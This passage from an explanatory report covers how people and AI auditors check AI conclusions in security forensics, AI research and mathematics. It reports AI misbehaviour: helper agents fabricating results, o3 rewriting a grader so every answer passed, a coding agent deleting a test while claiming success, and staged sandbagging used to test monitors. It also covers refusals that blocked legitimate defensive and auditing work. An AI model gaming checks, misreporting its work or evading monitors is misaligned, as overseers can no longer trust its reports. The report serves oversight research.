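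Suppose the company instead uses a refusal-removed model that reads the whole log but misreads 4% of the entries. The 4%, like the other figures, is invented. The model would misread about 16 of the entries on the break-in, whereas the filter hid 360. One of those 16 could be the entry that records the theft, but a modest loss of accuracy is probably still a smaller danger to this investigation than the filter. An altered model isn't necessarily the best choice, though, because an unaltered model without the filter could read the same 10,000 entries.

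### Access for verified defenders

Providers can offer that option by relaxing their filters for customers whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI introduced an access programme in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026), and Anthropic had its own from about April. A week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, SecureWorld reported a complaint by Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, that no leading provider gave legitimate incident responders a verified way around its filters. Given these programmes, her claim was too strong, but OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after the attack.

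Both companies have since widened access. In August, OpenAI split its Daybreak programme into two tiers, Blue and Red, and introduced a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). The more advanced model is for the higher tier (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*).

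OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it released to vetted users in April, extra training for security work as well as fewer refusals. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the company says that a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, beats its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Fewer refusals are therefore only one possible reason a customer might get better results from a Cyber model. The same article reports that some researchers say the limits on the Blue tier still put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use altered open-weight models.

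One accuracy figure comes from this programme. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that two EU cybersecurity bodies had several models, some of them from Daybreak, search 27 software projects for weaknesses. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the findings and confirmed 95% as genuine. The result is encouraging for that kind of work, but it does not show how many weaknesses the models missed or whether more heavily filtered models would have been less accurate.

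In August, Anthropic began putting its Mythos 5 model inside security products whose users receive only a finished result, such as a proposed fix to their code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is safer than direct access, because users cannot steer the model towards an attack. Restricting access this way may also make conclusions harder to review, since users may have no transcript in which to trace a claim or notice a gap.

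Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the filters on the company's generally available models block most cyber work, to limit what malicious users can do. In October the company reorganised direct access into three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, relaxes the filters for incident response and malware analysis and is open to individuals as well as organisations. The two higher tiers are for authorised attacks on an organisation's own or a client's systems, including critical infrastructure.

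According to Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, users may still encounter refusals and blocks on work that their tier allows. An investigator with Defense Access therefore cannot assume that the agent read everything. The programme also requires most members to let Anthropic retain their data, which may deter a company whose logs contain stolen passwords.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and on most of its products an administrator must then turn the access on. The attackers were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, so a company that applied when it discovered such an attack might get access just as the attack ended. DeGrazia passes on Hugging Face's advice that companies have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

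## Expert checks of finished AI research and forensic work

Short test questions can help a company choose a model before an attack, but they show little about whether the model's finished reports would satisfy a specialist. A specialist has to read a complete piece of work to judge that. In 2026, specialists did so with two research papers, a set of forensic analyses and some of the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published.

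### Two research papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took research questions from two not-yet-public submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. The agents couldn't find the answers online. The original authors, who had already spent months on the same questions, reviewed what the agents wrote.

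One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect changes in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and access to the web. They could give work to helper agents and ask for AI reviews of their drafts.

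The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to provide access, fix a bug in the agent program, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable writing. The original authors still rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detection paper 1 out of 6.

| Fault | Kind | What exposed it |
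|---|---|---|
| Helper agents made up or misreported results on five occasions | False fact | The coordinating agent's checks, before the final draft |
| A statistical error seemed to reverse the detection paper's main finding | False fact | The agent's own spot check |
| The detection paper concluded from a few failed attempts that no signal inside the model could work | Faulty inference | The original author and an AI reviewer |
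| The personas paper tested traits that looked hand-picked | Poor judgement | The original authors and an AI reviewer |
| Both papers ran onto a tenth page, against a limit of nine | Ignored instruction | A page count |

The coordinating agents had instructions to double-check their helpers' work, and they caught all five misreports that the team found in the logs, so none of these errors reached the reviewers. The team also read the agents' code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. A reviewer who traced every number in the two papers to its source might therefore have found nothing wrong.

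The reviewers objected to what the agents chose to test and what they concluded from it. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detection paper, called its main conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful signals. The agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that the problem had no solution of this kind, even though most of its budget was unspent. The task may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and did not let the agent report failure.

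An AI reviewer made the same objection as Nguyen, that six failed statistics do not rule out a seventh that works. The AI reviews contained many of the human experts' main criticisms but mixed them with minor ones. The agents treated all of them as about equally important, and added caveats when they needed better experiments. Over 15 rounds, the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft. This doesn't show that the reviewers can tell good papers from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

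Kirgis and colleagues worried that the agent program might be limiting the model's performance, so they gave the detection question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's program, Codex. This agent also ran experiments too small to settle the question and contributed nothing new. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the Claude agents had left more than half of their budget unspent. It found a dataset with real changes, while the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. The run suggests that the faults are not limited to one model or program, although the team reports no score from the original author for this run.

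All of this evidence comes from two research questions. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail both about a quarter of the time, and testing another model on one of them doesn't add a third question. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The core team says it is known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected how it designed the test and read the logs. These biases matter less because the papers were not close to acceptance.

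The team also wanted to test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, but could not because Anthropic limits what the model will do in frontier AI research.

### ChatGPT and forensic analysts

*AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (Sudhakaran and Kshetri, 2026) compared ChatGPT with experienced forensic researchers on five tasks in a laboratory at the Florida Institute of Technology. These tasks are much closer to the log case than a conference paper is. For the malware task, ChatGPT received 20 memory dumps (copies of a device's working memory), ten from infected machines and ten from clean ones.

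| Task | ChatGPT | Human analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Find malware in the memory dumps | Flagged ordinary system activity as malicious | Checked files against malware databases and told the two apart |
| Identify an attacker from an email's header | Sometimes named someone on the basis of forged data | Reported that the header alone could not identify the attacker |
| Reconstruct a phone user's activity from partial memory | Filled the gaps with invented activity | Marked the gaps as missing evidence |
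| Decide whether a video is authentic | Accepted a deepfake as real | Flagged the video as suspicious |
| Find insider threats in device logs | Flagged legitimate after-hours work, such as maintenance | Compared the logs with schedules and support tickets |

The deepfake is the only clear case in which ChatGPT missed something. In the other tasks it claimed too much, raising false alarms or inventing details. The wording of the requests may have contributed, since one was to "determine the attacker's identity", although the header did not contain enough information to identify the attacker. In the insider task, the analyst used schedules and support tickets that ChatGPT apparently did not have, so the analyst's better information may explain part of the difference.

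The laboratory's own researchers scored the answers by reading them. The paper says it quantifies error rates but reports none, even though a false-alarm rate for the ten clean memory dumps would have been easy to calculate. It also describes ChatGPT as faster without giving any times. The speed advantage is plausible, but the study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes ChatGPT can make than of how often it makes them or how much time it saves.

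Sudhakaran and Kshetri also tried having a person check the items that the AI flagged as suspicious. They report fewer false alarms and more cautious conclusions. However, a person who checks only flagged items will not find malware that the AI missed.

In the abstract for their session at the 2026 meeting of DFRWS, a digital forensics conference, Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) say AI is useful for generating leads, sorting documents and emails, and helping to write code. They say it should not drive decisions such as whether an image or video depicts a child. They call the examiner's duty to validate results "non-delegable", so an examiner cannot leave it to a lawyer or judge to decide whether the output is reliable.

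This is professional opinion, and the abstract gives no error rates. The distinction makes sense because an investigator normally follows up a lead before relying on it, so a false one mostly wastes time. But sorting is riskier than it sounds, because if a model marks an important email as irrelevant, nobody may ever read it.

### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematicians can use computers for part of the checking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from a test with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces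 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The writer supplies definitions, a statement and a proof, and a computer checks that every step follows from what came before. A writer can leave a gap by typing "sorry" or by adding an extra assumption, but a reviewer can have the computer look for both.

*Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman from Proofs and Prompts, shows the start of a Lean proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The formal statement is that no rational number *q* (a whole number or a fraction) satisfies *q* × *q* = 2. In Friedman's screenshot, Lean has underlined one step in red as an error.

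Suppose the writer fixes that step but accidentally declares *q* to be a whole number. Lean will also accept a correct proof of this statement, even if it is still titled "The square root of 2 is irrational". But the statement now means only that no whole number multiplied by itself gives 2, which is obvious, since 1 × 1 is 1 and 2 × 2 is already 4. Although Lean has checked the steps correctly, someone still has to read the statement and notice that it is not the one the writer intended.

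Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but he considers this basically an appeal to authority. In his view, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

### When Lean checks a different argument

The formal statement can be right while the accompanying written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The claim is that

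*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

This is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor is negative in that range. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The two expressions differ at *x* = 0, where the original is 1 and the faulty version is −1. The model found the correct factors and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw the faulty proof labeled "verified in Lean" would reasonably, but wrongly, trust every line of it.

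They found a similar mismatch in a much larger proof. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a written proof with a Lean version. One estimate in the written proof requires four more derivatives of a function than it controls. The corresponding Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker. In another passage, the two versions have different bounds and different arguments for them.

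Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The difference between the written proof and the Lean code still matters to mathematicians who want to use an estimate from the written proof, because the Lean check may not cover it.

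When the team asked GPT-6 Astra about the first mismatch, it located the relevant lines in under four minutes. A person could then compare them, much as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could open a tool call that an agent had identified. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, but this doesn't prevent a person from checking the translation of a particular text.

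Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about what Lean proofs establish. *FaithSieve* (2026) warns that a powerful proving program may prove the overall claim directly and so miss a local error in the original argument. *Unit* (2026) proposes giving each idea and lemma in a detailed written proof a named counterpart in the formal one. This makes the two proofs easier to compare but cannot establish that they match.

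### What happened to the 722 manuscripts

On October 7, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper, and that two related papers were withdrawn with it. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit did, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If the audit found it, OpenAI could have run that audit before publishing.

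Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but this counts only the serious errors that somebody found within a day. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI chose which results to release, so readers cannot work out from the manuscripts alone how often the model's attempts succeed.

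By late November, the corrections were better documented than the confirmations. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on the release's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Nobody had yet verified the proof. Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

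Another claim in the release is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is connected with the distribution of prime numbers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes it as a proof that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8. This would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude's help, and 72news.ru relays a newspaper report that researchers have verified it. If that proof is correct, OpenAI's claim about 7/8 is true, but the argument in its manuscript could still be faulty.

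Poor writing has slowed the checking. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her it was so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and got the answer that at least one of the prominent results was "a serious hallucination". That answer could be mistaken, so it can't settle whether the proof is wrong.

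Even a correct and readable proof may not be new. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. The website listing the problems called them "open" because its owner knew of no solution. A Lean check would not have exposed this mistake, because the mathematics could have been sound.

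OpenAI's assurances have also varied. The company said it took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and Lean proofs in an earlier, smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It described the October manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

### The cost of exposing a wrong conclusion

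A wrong step is easiest to expose in a Lean proof, because anyone with the code can run the check. A specialist has to read the statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. If the check fails, the proof does not work, but the theorem may still be true. Without a Lean version, an expert has to find the faulty line, which can take months even when the manuscript took a few hours of computing to produce. Outsiders cannot check work they have no access to. In October, OpenAI announced a result on another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory, but according to the Hindustan Times article, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

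In forensics, the work needed to check a claim depends on the claim. An analyst can compare a suspicious file with a malware database in minutes, and one support ticket may explain a late-night login. An invented event in a timeline takes longer to check, because the analyst must return to the original memory image to confirm that the data are missing. With the available evidence, analysts cannot settle some claims, such as who sent an email with a forged header. A false alarm, such as the report on the Chinese ship, is more likely to get a second look than a false reassurance, such as the verdict on the deepfake.

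The research papers took the most work to judge. The agent had supplied a script that reproduced all its results, so the calculations were easy to check, but running the script would not have exposed the faults that led to rejection. Finding those faults required people who knew the questions well and could spend days on a review, so Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers.

In the log case, rerunning the agent's searches is about as mechanical as checking a proof in Lean, but it takes a specialist to judge whether the empty results support the conclusion "The intruder took no customer data." Nguyen criticised the same kind of leap in the detection paper.

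## Experiments on people checking AI conclusions

Few organisations can have a specialist spend several days on every AI conclusion. A typical reviewer has minutes or hours, knows the subject less well than a published specialist, and reads the model's answer before looking at any evidence. Some of the clearest recent evidence on how such reviewers perform comes from security analysts.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an *error of commission* when they accept a wrong answer from the machine, as commanders did with the report on the Chinese ship's cargo. They make an *error of omission* when they overlook something because the machine did not flag it, such as the 50-minute gap in the network log.

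People often overlook things that seldom appear. The blogger Vivian Voss recounts an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe published in *Nature* in 2005, in which trained observers searched images for a target. Wolfe changed only how often the target appeared. Observers missed about 7% of the targets when they were common and 30% or more when they were rare, even if they knew about the effect in advance. No machine advised the observers, but the result is a problem for people who check AI, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors, so each remaining error is harder to notice.

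### A wrong all-clear

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested what happens when an AI agent's verdict is wrong. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts decided whether emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious were attacks or harmless. An AI agent made by Microsoft, Bono's employer, advised some of the analysts.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. A control group of 52 worked without AI and saw the emails in random order. The other 59 saw the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but did not know that AI was involved.

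The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create some mistakes. To make a false "not malicious" verdict, Bono changed the verdict on a real attack and attached an explanation that fitted the email. Each analyst received 25 emails, including one attack wrongly labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email wrongly labeled "malicious". The advised group learned in advance that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

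| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers with advice | Wrong answers without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | 12% | 18% |
| Attack | Not malicious (wrong) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw a wrong all-clear missed the attack nearly three times as often as those without advice. But the advice made them much less likely to raise a false alarm over a harmless email. The differences in the other two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

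Most of the emails were harmless, so the advised analysts did better overall. Weighting the four rates by the number of emails of each kind gives about 83% correct answers with advice and 68% without.

The nearly threefold increase therefore applies only to attacks that the agent had cleared. Each analyst had five attacks to find, and by the same weighting both groups missed about 0.9 of them on average. The advised analysts did a little better on the four attacks the agent had recognised and much worse on the fifth. If these rates held elsewhere, advice would reduce the total number of missed attacks only when the agent missed fewer than about one in six. That threshold may be too high, since the gain on the four recognised attacks could be luck.

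Analysts had some reason for this trust. They earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, and their pay depended on their points and speed. Someone who knew only that 95% of all-clears were correct would expect 0.95 points from agreeing with one and 0.2 from disagreeing. Disagreeing made sense only if the email itself raised the chance of an attack above 20%, and looking for signs of an attack took time.

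The order of the emails may also account for some of the 29-point difference. Only one of the last 20 emails that an advised analyst saw was an attack, whereas the control group's attacks could appear anywhere. Wolfe's observers missed more targets when targets were similarly rare, even without wrong advice. Data from the group that saw the agent's order but not its verdicts could separate the effect of the order from that of the advice, but Bono compares errors only between the advised and control groups.

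### Letting the machine close the case

Microsoft's product normally closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so no analyst sees them. Bono argues that the trial supports this practice, because analysts mostly agree with an all-clear and their time is better spent on suspected attacks. With this arrangement and an agent that made no mistakes, analysts found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. With an agent that made mistakes and a larger share of attacks among the emails, they found 3.1 times as many. Roughly four fifths of these gains came from having fewer harmless emails to read.

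The saving is real, but a rate per minute does not count the attacks that the agent misses. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are attacks, and the agent recognises 80% of the attacks. (Bono says that Microsoft's own measurements on large samples come close to that rate.) The agent then closes the other 24 attacks, and nobody sees them. At the rates in the trial, analysts who read those 24 emails with the agent's verdict beside them would catch about 13. Analysts who did not know the verdict would catch about 20, but they would also raise many more false alarms over harmless emails.

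Bono treats the analysts' agreement as a reason not to show them the cleared emails. It is at least as good a reason to show them the emails without the verdict, if a missed attack would do enough harm to justify the time spent on review.

A different test suggests that machines can dismiss far more attacks than this. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an AI model read alerts from a detection system and closed those it considered harmless. It cut false alarms by about 90%, from roughly 33 a day to 3. But 59 of the alerts showed the model an event from a real attack, and it closed 21 to 31 of these, depending on the run. This removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue entirely, so the analysts could not have caught these mistakes.

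### Where people with AI did better

People with AI also beat people alone in the Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025). (An SOC is a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks.) Analysts investigated simulated alerts with or without a product from Dropzone AI. Those who used it were 22 to 29% more accurate and finished 45 to 61% faster. According to the Alliance's companion article, *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, 148 people worked on two alerts, one about Amazon's cloud storage and one about Microsoft's login service.

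With only two alerts, a product that happens to handle both well will look very good. An average can also hide the cases that matter most to a reviewer, as it would have hidden the wrong all-clears in Bono's trial.

The improvement is still worth having. In Bono's trial, analysts without AI called more than a third of the harmless emails malicious, so unaided people are not a very high standard. A company that investigates every such false alarm may have less time for real attacks.

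### Explanations, confidence and judging first

Reviewers can miss where a model went wrong even when it explains its verdict, as people often suggest it should. The wrong all-clears in Bono's trial came with explanations, and 46% of the advised analysts' answers on them were still wrong. For an attack that imitated a Microsoft 365 email, for instance, Bono used the agent's explanation of a genuine Microsoft 365 email, after checking that no detail obviously contradicted the attack.

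An analyst could compare such an explanation with the email and find nothing false in it, because the signs of an attack were in the parts it left out, such as the address behind a link. Accepting the verdict was an error of commission, but many analysts may have made it because they didn't check those parts. A real agent's wrong explanation might be easier to detect, since an agent that misreads an email may also describe something that isn't there.

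Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a related concern that when an agent submits code with an account of what it did and why, the reviewer tends to accept the stated purpose and check less independently. The concern comes from researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied accident-prevention methods from aviation and nuclear power to a typical AI developer. They analyzed how things could go wrong and did not measure how often reviewers are misled, but their analysis fits Bono's result.

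Bono's trial cannot show whether the explanations themselves did harm, because the advised analysts received the verdict, explanation and accuracy figures together, and any of the three could have made them more trusting. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security staff's views on AI, proposes an experiment that would separate such influences. Senior and junior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help, while the researchers varied whether the model gave its reasoning, cited sources or showed how confident it was. The staff in that study worried more about relying too much on AI than about AI making things up, but many were willing to adopt it anyway because of competition.

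These aids may have different effects. Analysts in Bono's trial could use the 95% figure to judge how far to trust all-clears in general, but not to identify the wrong one, because the figure was the same for every email. A separate confidence score for each verdict could help them do that if the scores were lower for wrong verdicts. If an agent's scores are just as high for its mistakes, they only make those mistakes more persuasive.

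Unlike a confidence score, a cited source gives the reviewer something to check. It helps only if the reviewer opens it and it covers the disputed point. In the log case, the report could cite a real entry showing the intruder active at 05:40, and the reviewer would still not learn that the activity continued until 07:15.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer should protect a reviewer from being led by it. Bono's control group gives some idea of the benefit, since analysts who never saw the agent's verdict missed far fewer of the attacks it had cleared. But a reviewer who judges first and then learns that the AI disagrees may abandon a correct answer, and the trial didn't test this because the control group didn't see the verdict afterwards either. The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, because speed affected analysts' pay in every group.

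When AI models check other models, seeing the reviewed model's written reasoning sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. METR (2025) found that reading an agent's reasoning was essential for detecting deliberate underperformance, which often left no sign in the agent's output. It made little difference for detecting cheating, which was usually visible in the agent's code. But in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model checking a closely related one missed more than twice as many violations when it received the full reasoning as well as the record of actions, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's account does not explain the difference. The reasoning may have supplied innocent-sounding excuses for actions that would otherwise have looked suspicious.

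The quality of an agent's working files may also matter. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a research agent of that name and a test of how easily an AI auditor can check its work. The researchers took 50 claims from each of three systems' reports, made some of them false, and gave the auditor each system's working files. The auditor found a larger share of the false claims in DiscoveryAgent's work than in the others', even among claims of similar difficulty. The result comes from the agent's own developers, but it makes sense that an auditor finds more false claims when an agent leaves clearer files.

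Some checks don't rely on the AI's explanation. The Ethereum Foundation's *triage is the product* (2026) describes how the foundation's staff handle reports of software flaws from AI agents. However well argued a report is, they don't count it as a finding until it comes with a program that triggers the flaw in the real code and works for someone who didn't write it. The foundation finds this rule most useful for weeding out false reports, including cases where the agent seems to succeed for the wrong reason.

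This works because the claim is that something exists, which a demonstration can prove. Nobody can write such a program to prove that the intruder took no customer data.

### AI models as auditors

If people miss errors and have too little time, another AI model could do a first round of checking. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has already used AI reviewers to look for cheating in its tests because it was not feasible for people to read every transcript.

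To find out how good such reviewers are, a researcher needs transcripts in which people have already established what happened. METR's MALT collection contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. It concentrates on two kinds of misconduct, *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task) and *sandbagging* (deliberately performing worse than one could). METR reported results on the 2,690 transcripts that its staff and contractors reviewed by hand.

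An AI auditor gives each transcript a suspicion score, and the user decides how high the score must be for the transcript to be flagged. METR set this threshold so that the auditor wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts. At that threshold, the best auditors caught between 80 and 90% of the misconduct.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in October 2026 with two of METR's original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

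In one case that every model recognised, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming problem. It noticed that it shared some code with the program grading it, and changed the grading function so that every answer passed. It had described this trick plainly in its reasoning.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, which appears to cover the same study, gives more exact figures. GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and auditors caught 71 to 81% of the sandbagging. OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

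Both sets of results probably overstate how well the auditors would do in practice. METR had very few natural examples of sandbagging-like behaviour. To produce most of the other examples, it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its work and then had another model remove any mention of that instruction from the reasoning. METR warns that the resulting behaviour is often obvious, and that an agent acting on its own might be more subtle.

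The auditors were also looking for misconduct, which is different from a wrong conclusion. An agent can search the wrong dates in a log without cheating or holding back, so its transcript may show no misconduct. An auditor that catches 98% of reward hacking could miss most mistakes of this kind.

Refusals also affected the auditing. Hall and Thompson wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to classify the logs. Different instructions might have worked, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An organisation could have the same problem after an incident if one model does the investigation but the organisation's preferred auditor refuses to read the transcript.

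People may be no better than machines at checking AI conclusions. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors were only slightly better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest work.

### Why most flags can be false

A checker that judges most conclusions correctly can still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conclusions are wrong, and a checker flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It catches 45 errors and misses 5, but it also flags 95 of the 950 correct conclusions. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are real errors.

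The share of real errors among the flags depends heavily on how common errors are, even if the checker stays the same.

| Wrong conclusions per 1,000 | Errors flagged | Correct conclusions flagged | Share of flags that are real errors | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 50 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 |

The first row resembles many tests of AI checkers. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, pairs each of its 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless one, so half of its cases are bad. This is a sensible way to measure how often a checker misses misbehaviour and how often it raises a false alarm, which the benchmark reports separately. But if nine in ten flags are right on such a test, a much smaller share will be right at work, where misbehaviour is less common.

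Real rates of misconduct are much lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted a project's tests to a new format, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. A checker that caught 90% of such sessions and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would raise about 155 correct flags and 421 false ones.

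An auditor with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce the ratio of false alarms to catches that OpenTools reports if about 3% of the transcripts contained reward hacking. The ratio therefore doesn't indicate an unusually poor auditor.

Even a checker with many false alarms can save a lot of work. In the example with 50 errors, a reviewer without a checker has to read 20 conclusions on average to find a mistake. A reviewer who reads only the flagged conclusions has to read about three. Errors are much rarer among the unflagged conclusions, but 5 of the 860 are still wrong.

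The errors that remain at the end also depend on who reviews the flags. As a rough illustration, suppose reviewers handled the 140 flags as Bono's advised analysts handled the agent's warnings, confirming 88% of the correct ones and 54% of the wrong ones. They would confirm the flags on about 40 of the 45 real errors and about 51 of the 95 correct conclusions, so more than half of the conclusions they rejected would have been right. Bono built the wrong warnings from only five emails, and those emails may have been unusually confusing, so reviewers elsewhere could do considerably better.

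Constant false alarms can also wear reviewers down. According to Voss, 85 to 99% of hospital monitor alarms are false or need no action, and nurses stop responding to them. A reviewer who has dismissed ten false flags in a row may well look less carefully at the eleventh.

Lowering the checker's sensitivity reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. *AutoMonitor-Bench* found this trade-off in most of the 22 models it tested. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tried are unsuitable where catching nearly every case is vital, but very useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

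This second use may seem odd when most flags are false, but an estimate doesn't need to identify the real ones. If a checker catches a share *c* of errors, wrongly flags a share *a* of correct conclusions and flags a share *f* of everything, the proportion of errors is

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*).

In the example, *f* is 14%, *a* is 10% and *c* is 90%, so *p* is 4/80, or 5%, which is correct. The method requires accurate values for the checker's error rates. If the true false-alarm rate were 12% and everything else stayed the same, the real proportion of errors would be about 2.6%, and the estimate of 5% would be nearly twice that. The checker's error rates can change when it moves from a test to real work.

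### Checkers that share the mistake

A second checker may find some of the five errors that the first one misses, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If it catches 90% of errors and its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, it will probably find four or five of them. It will find none if it fails on exactly the same cases, even if its average score is high.

The value of agreement between checkers also depends on whether their mistakes are related. If their mistakes are unrelated, a reviewer who examines only the conclusions both checkers flag is left with about 40 real errors and 10 correct conclusions, so four in five flags are real. If the checkers make identical mistakes, all 140 flags remain, and their agreement only gives the reviewer false confidence.

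Two AI models can share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text and had similar training. If both learned the wrong meaning of a log code, the original model's misreading will look correct to the checker. Copies of the same model are the extreme case. METR and Redwood's investigators, for example, found that a second analysis agent was even more sympathetic to an attacker than the first. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the same warning about its test of related OpenAI models, according to Exame.

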